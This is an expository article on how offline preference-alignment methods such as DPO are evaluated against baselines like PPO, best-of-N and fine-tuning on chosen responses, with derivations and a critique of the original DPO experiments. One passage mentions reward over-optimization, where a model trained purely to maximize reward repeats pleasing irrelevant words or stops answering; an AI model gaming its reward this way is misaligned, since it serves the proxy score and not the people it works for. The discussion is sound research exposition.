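# Reference baselines for evaluating offline preference-alignment methods

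## Offline and online preference training, and what a baseline is for

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, record which of two responses to the same prompt people (or another model) prefer, and train the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model keeps generating new responses during training, and a second model, trained on the recorded preferences, scores them. Offline methods train only on the stored comparisons, without generating new responses during training.

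Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO, the best-known offline method, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Much of its appeal is that it needs less memory and computation than PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm of early RLHF. According to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), PPO has to load up to four models at once: the model in training, a frozen reference copy, a reward model and a "critic" that predicts rewards. DPO needs only the first two, and since the reference copy never changes, a developer can compute its outputs once and store them. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists several 2025 models that went through a DPO stage, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, though he regards DPO as a path to a solid model rather than the best one.

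Whether the saving lowers quality depends a good deal on the baseline. The same DPO-trained model could easily beat its starting point, tie with another offline method and lose to online training. A paper that reports only one of these results gives a very incomplete picture.

### From example responses to preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first: developers collect prompts with good responses and train the pretrained model to reproduce those responses token by token. Preference training usually starts from the resulting SFT model. A frozen copy of it also serves as the reference policy, the point from which the model in training should not stray too far. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs.)

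The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and a person picks one. These labels are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), people chose the best of four texts, so random guessing would give 25% agreement. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on one of these tasks and 46% on the other.

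A model of preferences therefore has to allow for labels that go the "wrong" way. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and treats each label as the toss of a weighted coin:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

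Developers train a reward model to estimate the hidden reward. It is typically the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the stored pairs, which teaches the model to classify which response in a pair won.

### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

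The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, based on KL divergence. KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the model's own responses, measured in nats. At 5 nats, a typical response of the trained model is about 150 times as probable under that model as under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

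The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and is reasonably accurate only on text that resembles its training data. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and to keep the text coherent. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model trained only to maximize reward may repeat pleasing but irrelevant words or, if the reward is for safety, stop answering altogether.

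### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that this objective has an exact solution on paper. Writing the KL divergence out as an average log-ratio puts everything under one expectation. For a given prompt the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

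The denominator on the right is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. These products do not add up to 1, so one divides them by their sum over all possible responses, $Z(x)$, and gets a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. If the only two possible responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy generates the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

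Nobody can use this formula directly on a language model, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible text. But one can solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Now insert this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the term cancels. What remains is a probability of each label in terms of policies alone. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the probability of the recorded labels gives the DPO loss, which training averages over all pairs:

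$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

This is the earlier reward-model loss with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio. Training with it requires no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

However, the derivation ties the DPO loss to the RLHF objective only at the optimum, and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover the possible responses. Xiong and colleagues argue that DPO would need an infinite dataset spanning all prompts and responses to converge to $\pi^*$. Real datasets hold two responses per prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that lowering the DPO loss is not theoretically guaranteed to raise expected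 reward.

### One loss value, two very different models

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the trained model has a log-ratio of +2 for the chosen response in a pair and −3 for the rejected one. The argument of $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The lower loss reflects progress, since the chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference policy and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable.

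Suppose the log-ratios are −5 and −10 instead. The difference is still 5 and the loss is still 0.47, but the chosen response is now about 150 times less probable than it was at the start. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it does not fix the probability of the chosen response. Probabilities sum to 1, so the probability that both responses lost has gone to other texts, and the pair contains no information about whether those texts are good.

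Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the log-probability of the chosen response can still drift down as the margin widens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and find that it can be severe. When they trained a model to refuse unsafe prompts, probability could move from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. They trace such failures to pairs whose two responses are too similar, and show that filtering out those pairs can prevent the problem. A low training loss is therefore no evidence of good responses, so anyone evaluating an offline method has to sample from the trained model and judge its responses.

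### Policy-gradient training, and the other meaning of "baseline"

Policy-gradient methods optimize the RLHF objective by trial and error. At each step, the current model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Subtracting the KL penalty from each score gives a net reward $R(x,y)$. The optimizer then moves the parameters in the direction $(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so that responses with a net reward above $b$ become more probable and those below it less so. The updated model writes the next batch. Responses from the current version of the model are "on-policy". REINFORCE is little more than this rule, PPO adds the critic and a limit on how far each update can go, and GRPO sets $b$ to the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. If the model starts to assign more probability to strange texts, as the second model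 above does, those texts appear among the samples and the reward model scores them, which helps only as far as the reward model can tell that they are bad.

The quantity $b$ is also called a "baseline", which can cause confusion. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 3, 4, 5 and 8. Without $b$, the update pushes up the probability of all four, including the worst. With $b$ set to their average of 5, it pushes up the probability of the response that scored 8, pushes down those that scored 3 and 4, and leaves the one that scored 5 alone. Subtracting $b$ makes training steps less noisy, but it doesn't show which of two methods is better. Ahmadian and colleagues use both senses in one paper: they report that their method beats "key baselines" such as PPO and DPO, and they also describe the baseline that it subtracts from the reward. The unambiguous name for $b$ is "variance-reduction baseline",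 while "baseline" alone means a method whose score is compared with a new method's.

### Three set-ups that share two names

In preference training, "online" and "offline" apply separately to the responses the model trains on and to the preference labels. Either may be collected before training or generated during it.

An offline method such as DPO uses stored responses and stored labels. In fixed-label RLHF, developers train a reward model once, on stored labels, and it then scores fresh responses throughout reinforcement learning. In fresh-label RLHF, labelers also judge responses from the current model during training, and the reward model learns from their new labels. Reward models typically learn from stored data because human labels on demand are expensive, according to *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024). Some developers have still paid for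 fresh labels. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic's and Meta's early RLHF work, in which crowdworkers compared responses from newly trained models roughly every week.

Ziegler and colleagues compared the second and third set-ups in 2019. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with fresh labels 71% of the time. On two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, fresh labels made almost no difference (50% and 52%). They left error bars off one set of human evaluations because they had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs, so these figures are better evidence of which model people preferred than of how large the preference was. Still, the summarization result suggests that stored and fresh labels can produce noticeably different models even when both train on their own fresh responses.

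Fixed-label RLHF, the set-up in the middle, has no settled name. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call it online because the policy trains on fresh responses. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, call it "offline RLHF" because they collect every label on responses from the SFT model. They then fit a reward model to those labels before the policy trains on its own samples. They use "online" for fresh-label RLHF with an update after every 64 prompts. They also test a "periodic" version, which collects labels on responses from a newly trained policy every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels.

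Both teams work at Google DeepMind, and both report that online beats offline. Yet fixed-label training is the winner in one paper and the loser in the other. Asghari and colleagues even cite the earlier result in support of online methods, and attribute the advantage to on-policy sampling, although their own offline pipeline samples on-policy when it trains the policy. (The match is not perfect, since Tang and colleagues use a DPO-like loss on the fresh responses and Asghari and colleagues a variant of REINFORCE. In where responses and labels come from, the two pipelines agree.)

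| Set-up | Responses in training | Preference labels | Who says "offline" | Who says "online" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline methods | Stored | Stored | General usage | – |
| Fixed-label RLHF | Fresh | Stored | Ziegler and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues; Asghari and colleagues | Tang and colleagues; Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Fresh-label RLHF | Fresh | Fresh | – | General usage |

Overviews of the field define the difference between offline and online preference training differently. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases it on whether new preference data come in during training, while *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) bases it on whether the model gathers examples by interacting with its environment.

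*BPO* (2024) defines a method as online if it trains on responses from any intermediate version of the model, and as on-policy only if the responses always come from the current version. By these definitions, DPO on pairs that developers regenerate at intervals (semi-online or iterative DPO) is online but not strictly on-policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), however, describes such methods as only partially online. To interpret a claim that online training performed better, a reader first needs to know which model wrote the responses and when the labels were made.

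### Three questions, three kinds of baseline

To measure whether preference training helped at all, the baseline should be the model that training started from. Where Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, they first fine-tuned a pretrained model on the chosen responses and then ran DPO. Comparing the result with the pretrained model would therefore include the effect of that fine-tuning in the gain. A harder test is best-of-N, which samples several responses from the starting model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. If a trained model cannot match it, the preference data were more useful for choosing among the starting model's responses than for training the model.

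Dozens of offline methods modify the DPO loss. Beating the starting model doesn't show that the modification helped, since plain DPO might have done as well. The right baseline is DPO trained from the same starting model on the same pairs, with as much effort spent on tuning its settings as on the new method's. Tuning matters because $\beta$ changes DPO's behavior drastically, and Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. The size of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to a weight that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. For the pair in the worked example, with its log-ratios 5 apart, the weight is 0.44 at $\beta = 0.05$ and about one hundred-billionth at $\beta = 5$, where the pair has almost no effect on training. A new method that beats DPO at a single $\beta$ taken from earlier work might therefore not beat DPO at a better $\beta$. Lambert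 thinks the choice among these losses matters far less than the starting model and the data.

Only a comparison with online training can show how much an offline method loses by not using fresh samples. PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its use of a reward model and its sampling, so a gap between the two could come from any of these. Tang and colleagues narrowed down the cause by running the same loss on stored responses and on fresh ones, and by training the model that labels the fresh responses on the same stored pairs that the offline side used. They point out that the outcome was not obvious in advance, because both sides draw on the same human judgments, whereas the online learner in ordinary reinforcement learning has access to the true reward. This shared data makes fixed-label RLHF the right baseline for measuring the effect of using stored responses. Fresh-label RLHF also has labels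 on the newer model's responses, so if an offline method does worse, the comparison alone cannot show how much of the gap a larger or more recent set of labels would have closed.

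## The baselines in the first DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues released the DPO paper in May 2023. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to get open-source versions of RLHF to work at the time, and that most "aligned" models had gone through SFT only. A good PPO baseline was hard to obtain, which affects how to interpret the results.

The experiments cover three tasks. In controlled sentiment generation, GPT-2 large is given the first few words of a film review and must continue it in a positive tone. In summarization, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) writes a "TL;DR", or short summary, of a Reddit post. The preference pairs for this task come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project. In single-turn dialogue, Pythia-2.8B answers one user query from a dataset of 170,000 conversations that Anthropic collected and labeled.

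No single baseline appears in the same form in all three tasks:

| Baseline | What a comparison with it tests | Sentiment | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with a prompt | Whether fine-tuning helps at all | – | GPT-J, no examples in the prompt | Pythia-2.8B, two examples in the prompt |
| SFT model | Whether preference training adds anything | Starting point, at zero KL | Yes | Same model as in the next row |
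| Fine-tuning on chosen responses only | Whether the rejected responses help | Yes | Yes | Yes, and also DPO's starting model |
| Unlikelihood training | Whether DPO's weighting and reference policy help | Yes | Left out | Left out |
| PPO with a learned reward | Whether reinforcement learning on the same preferences does better | Yes | Yes | Only another group's model |
| PPO with the true reward | Whether reward-model errors explain PPO's result | Yes, two versions | True reward unknown | True reward unknown |
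| Best-of-N | Whether training beats picking from several samples | – | Yes | Yes, N = 128 |

The chosen-only baseline is SFT on the preferred response in each pair. It doesn't use the rejected responses, so if DPO does no better, it has gained nothing from them.

Unlikelihood training uses the rejected responses directly. It minimizes $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Halving the rejected response's probability lowers this loss by $0.69\alpha$ whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so the downward push, unlike DPO's, never weakens. Rafailov and colleagues left unlikelihood out of the summarization and dialogue results because the models it produced for those tasks wrote mostly meaningless text, which they attributed to the unconstrained push.

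### The reward-KL curve

Sentiment is the only one of the three tasks with a known true reward. A pretrained classifier scores how positive a text is, and Rafailov and colleagues used those scores to label the training pairs and to grade the trained models. For each of 25,000 prompts, they sampled four continuations from the SFT model and formed all six possible pairs, for a total of 150,000 pairs.

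They then trained each method several times with different limits on how far the model could move from the reference policy. For DPO they set $\beta$ to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. For PPO they set a target KL divergence of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and for unlikelihood they varied $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 1. Fine-tuning on chosen responses has no comparable setting, so they changed only the seed. The sweep came to 22 runs. After every 100 training steps they measured the model's average true reward on test prompts and its KL divergence from the reference policy.

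Each measurement is a point on a plot with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The upper edge of a method's points is its reward-KL curve, or frontier, which shows the highest reward the method reached at each KL divergence from the reference policy.

The distance matters because developers want more than high reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a small KL divergence as a sign that the model has largely kept its original abilities. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL divergence as the amount of optimization a method has applied.

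With one point per method, a reader can't separate a better method from a looser constraint. Suppose method A ends with a reward of 0.90 at a KL divergence of 12 nats, and method B with 0.85 at 4 nats. A ranks first by final reward. But if A's reward was only 0.75 at 4 nats, B has the higher reward at the same divergence, and A may be ahead only because it was allowed to move further. Giving both methods the same $\beta$ doesn't solve this, because they can still end at quite different divergences. According to Lambert, DPO's final KL divergence follows from the dataset and $\beta$, whereas online training applies the penalty to each fresh sample, and some runs adjust its strength during training.

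*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals well with the problem. Its method corrects the reward model as the policy changes, but it also restarts the KL penalty from the latest policy after each round, which loosens the constraint. Any gain in reward could have come from the loosening alone, so the researchers also trained ordinary PPO with weaker penalties. PPO's score rose, but neither its best score nor its reward-KL trade-off matched the new method's.

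The vertical axis also has to show the gold reward (the score treated as the truth), because a model's proxy score can rise while its real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies this effect. Showing the gold reward is easy in the sentiment task, where the classifier's score is the gold reward by definition.

### PPO with the true reward

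DPO had the highest reward-KL frontier in the sentiment experiment. It beat both PPO trained on a learned reward and PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. The second result looks very strong at first, because errors in a learned reward model can't explain it.

But this result is mostly evidence about how well PPO was working. For a given true reward, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the RLHF objective has the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, because any policy with a higher reward at the same divergence would also score higher on the objective. Varying $\beta$ therefore traces out the best possible frontier. PPO with the true reward optimizes this objective directly, so if DPO got a higher reward at the same divergence, PPO must have fallen short of its own optimum. The experiment shows that DPO optimized better with these settings and this amount of training, but not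 that it reaches rewards a better PPO run would miss.

Rafailov and colleagues put some work into PPO here. They ran one version with the default settings of TRL, an open-source training library, and a second with normalized rewards, larger batches of 1,024 samples and further tuning. They used the same improvements for PPO with the learned reward. They also tried four target KL values per version, so they arguably gave PPO as much attention as DPO.

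The task suited DPO, though. All the training pairs came from the model that DPO started from, and the classifier always marked the higher-scoring text as the winner, so the labels contained no noise. The texts were short and were judged on only one quality. Few real preference datasets come as close to the full coverage that DPO's derivation assumes.

### Summarization, and the check on GPT-4

In the summarization experiment, DPO, PPO and fine-tuning on chosen responses all started from the same GPT-J model, which had already been fine-tuned on human-written summaries. People had labeled preferences between summaries from a different but similar model, so this time the pairs were not sampled from the model DPO started from.

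Summarization has no true reward function, so GPT-4 compared each model's summary with the human-written one in the dataset. DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's was 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of plain GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-N's. Fine-tuning on chosen responses barely improved on the SFT model, which suggests that DPO's gains came from contrasting chosen summaries with rejected ones, not just from training on more good summaries.

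Rafailov and colleagues also tested both models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO still won more often than PPO, but both now lost most comparisons with the reference summaries. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% and PPO won 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%.

These results are much weaker evidence than the sentiment curves. Rafailov and colleagues used a single $\beta$ of 0.5 and wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned it, so DPO might have done even better with tuning. They also describe no search over PPO's settings for this task. The temperature sweep only changes how a trained model is sampled, so it doesn't show how PPO would have done with another KL penalty or learning rate. The 4-point lead compares one DPO model with one PPO model, and the paper doesn't report the KL divergence of either from their starting point.

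"Direct Preference Optimization" tested whether GPT-4 was a reasonable judge by having about two dozen volunteers, most of them Stanford students, compare pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary covered the important information better, and the concise prompt also asked which was more concise.

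| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgments | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 (simple) | Win rate, GPT-4 (concise) | GPT-4 (concise) agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% | 67% | 65% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% | 79% | – |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% | 85% | 87% |

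GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so Rafailov and colleagues accepted it as a stand-in for human judges. But the method that won depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO with the simple prompt, and DPO to PPO with the concise one. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones, having noticed that GPT-4 otherwise favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. That is a sensible reason, and the human judges also preferred DPO. Even with the concise prompt, though, GPT-4 put the SFT model's win rate 11 points below the human figure, so agreement on individual pairs doesn't guarantee an accurate win rate.

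If all 272 human judgments were independent, the 95% interval around the 58% result would run from about 52% to 64%. The actual interval is somewhat wider because two people judged many of the same pairs.

### Best-of-N: a baseline without training

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used best-of-N in 2020 as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues valued it because it separates the quality of the reward model from the quality of PPO's optimization. If best-of-N does well and PPO does badly with the same reward model, the problem is probably in the PPO run.

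Best-of-N changes the distribution of responses, so it has a KL divergence from the starting model even though no parameter changes. For a given prompt, let $u$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a particular response. For a random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N responses has a $u$ below some value only if all N do, which happens with probability $u^N$. Its density is therefore $N u^{N-1}$, compared with a density of 1 for a single sample, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

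$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For N = 128 it is 3.86 nats. Eight times as much sampling therefore adds only about 2 nats.

Many papers have used this expression as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. The derivation treats $u$ as continuous, which is nearly right when every response is so unlikely that N samples rarely include duplicates. The approximation fails when a few responses dominate. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At best, best-of-N always returns the good one, which is 0.69 nats from the starting model for any N. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N. They found a similar gap with a real model, Gemma 9B, on prompts that allow little variety in the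 response, such as a question about the capital of France.

When a researcher uses the formula to place best-of-N on a reward-KL plot, an error in this direction puts it too far to the right and makes it look worse than it is.

The win rate of best-of-N against a single response from the starting model also has a simple bound. If we draw N + 1 responses from that model, give N of them to best-of-N and use the other as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-N therefore wins with probability N/(N + 1), or slightly less when ties are possible. The bound is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 99% for N = 128. This assumes that the reward model that made the selection is also the judge. People or GPT-4 will sometimes disagree with it, and the win rate by their judgment can be much lower.

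Best-of-N is still a demanding baseline. In Beirami and colleagues' worked examples, its win rate was close to the highest possible at the same KL divergence. They also cite earlier experiments in which it outperformed KL-regularized reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. OpenAI reports that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preference.

At inference, Best-of-128 generates and scores 128 responses for every query, while a DPO model generates one. Rafailov and colleagues tried N from 1 to 128, found that the gains leveled off between 64 and 128, and called the method impractical even at moderate N.

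How much this computation should count depends on what one wants to compare. Another sampling method from Beirami and colleagues, which draws responses until one scores above a threshold, illustrates this. If a share $w$ of responses passes, the method takes $1/w$ samples on average, its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/w)$ and its win rate against that model is $1 - w/2$. Matching the 94% win rate of best-of-16 requires a $w$ of 2/17. The threshold method then needs 8.5 samples on average, about half as many as best-of-16, but its KL divergence is 2.14 nats instead of 1.84, so it does worse on the reward-KL curve.

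Rafailov and colleagues left best-of-N out of the sentiment experiment, although they could have added its curve without training anything and used it to check PPO with the true reward. If PPO's curve had also fallen below best-of-N's on the same classifier, the PPO runs would clearly have been weak, even without comparing them to DPO.

### Dialogue without a PPO run

In the dialogue task, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the chosen responses in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to win more than half of these comparisons, and it did about as well as, or better than, best-of-128.

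Rafailov and colleagues trained no PPO model for this task. They tried a publicly available one that another group had trained with PPO on the same data, but could find no prompt or temperature with which it beat the pretrained Pythia-2.8B, which had no fine-tuning. This result is very weak evidence about PPO, because poor settings, a poor reward model or a mismatch in prompt format might have caused it.

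They therefore treated best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO, reasoning that both methods optimize the same reward and citing the summarization results. The argument is plausible but weak. Best-of-128 can be at most 3.86 nats from its starting model, whereas they had set PPO targets of up to 12 nats in the sentiment task. At that greater distance, a good PPO run might find better answers than any of the 128 samples, or a bad one might exploit the reward model. The summarization results can't show which would have happened here, because they come from a different task, model and dataset.

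*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) concludes in its abstract that DPO exceeds PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment and matches or improves response quality in summarization and dialogue. The sentiment claim holds for the PPO versions tested. For summarization, the evidence is a modest lead over one PPO model, with some support from human evaluation. The dialogue results support the claim that DPO matches best-of-128 with a small fraction of the inference compute, which is valuable, but they don't show that it matches PPO. Later papers, including *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), got stronger results from PPO.

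### What papers of 2025 and 2026 kept

A paper on a new offline loss can now leave out most of the 2023 baselines. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) compare their method, MMPO, with DPO and with SimPO, an offline method that needs no reference policy. They don't compare it with PPO, best-of-N, unlikelihood training or fine-tuning on chosen responses. They report that, on models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, MMPO is less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO and SimPO and reaches competitive or better win rates. These results can support a claim that MMPO is a better offline loss, but they don't help a developer choose between offline training and best-of-N or PPO.

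They did keep the idea behind the reward-KL curve. They trained each method with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 for five epochs (passes through the data), and plotted win rate against average accuracy on ten tests of general language ability. KL divergence indicates only indirectly whether a model has kept its abilities, while these tests measure some of them directly. If a method raises win rate by damaging the model, its line on the plot falls from left to right.

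Their way of choosing settings is less convincing. They picked those with the highest "reward accuracy", the share of held-out pairs in which the model's internal score ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. For every model, the smallest $\beta$ did best on this measure. But high reward accuracy doesn't ensure good responses, because likelihood displacement can occur even when a model ranks the pair correctly. The separate runs at three values of $\beta$ partly make up for this weakness.

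Research on online RLHF still uses PPO and the reward-KL curve. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses both, with a gold reward model in place of human judges, and adds narrower baselines to isolate each part of the new method. One changes PPO only by resetting its optimizer and critic between rounds, to test whether the restart alone explains the gain. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues also compared RLHF pipelines with one another.

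Beirami and colleagues also list best-of-N as a strong baseline in studies of how extra computation at inference improves answers. Developers train models to imitate its outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2, so that the repeated sampling is done only during training instead of at every query.

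## Eight offline methods under equal tuning

Papers that introduce an offline method usually report that it beats DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether such results hold when every method gets a similar amount of tuning. They trained eight offline methods, including DPO, from the same starting models on the same preference pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, three methods scored up to 1.5 points higher than DPO on the main benchmark, and the other four scored 3.6 to 6 points lower.

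Such comparisons are rare because they require so much compute. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, describe evaluating these methods on language models as prohibitively expensive and noisy, and ran their own comparison on simulated control tasks instead. A single training run by Gorbatovski and colleagues took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and their experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

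### Making the methods comparable

Six of the methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO) normally start from an SFT model. ORPO and ASFT normally start from a pretrained model and do everything in one stage. Their loss adds an SFT term, which teaches the model to imitate the chosen response, to a preference term. ORPO's preference term is

$$-\log\sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big), \qquad o(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)},$$

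where $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the response. This has the same form as the DPO loss, with log-odds in place of the log-ratio to the reference policy, but it has no $\beta$.

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran ORPO's SFT as a separate first stage and then trained on the preference term alone. They also multiplied each log-odds by a $\beta$, so $\beta = 1$ gives the original preference term. As in DPO, $\beta$ controls how quickly the updates shrink once the model ranks a pair correctly. It isn't the weight on a KL penalty, because ORPO has no reference policy.

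They tested the first change on Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are win rates in percent on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judge compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
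| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| ASFT in one stage | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT with its SFT term | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT without its SFT term | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

An extra SFT stage did not help on its own. ORPO improved only when the SFT term was also absent from the second stage, which suggests that continued imitation of the chosen responses was holding the preference term back. Poor tuning of the one-stage version is a less likely explanation, since it got a search over three learning rates, four weights for the preference term and one or two epochs, while the two-stage version got three learning rates. (The best weight was the largest they tried, so a still larger one might have done better.)

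DPO scored 8.6 points higher than one-stage ORPO. That gap is useful to a developer choosing between the two complete recipes, but not very useful for comparing their preference losses. With the SFT stage separated, ORPO is 0.7 points ahead of DPO on the length-controlled rate and more than 2 points behind on the other two measures. Each length-controlled score has a standard error of about 0.85, so the 0.7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

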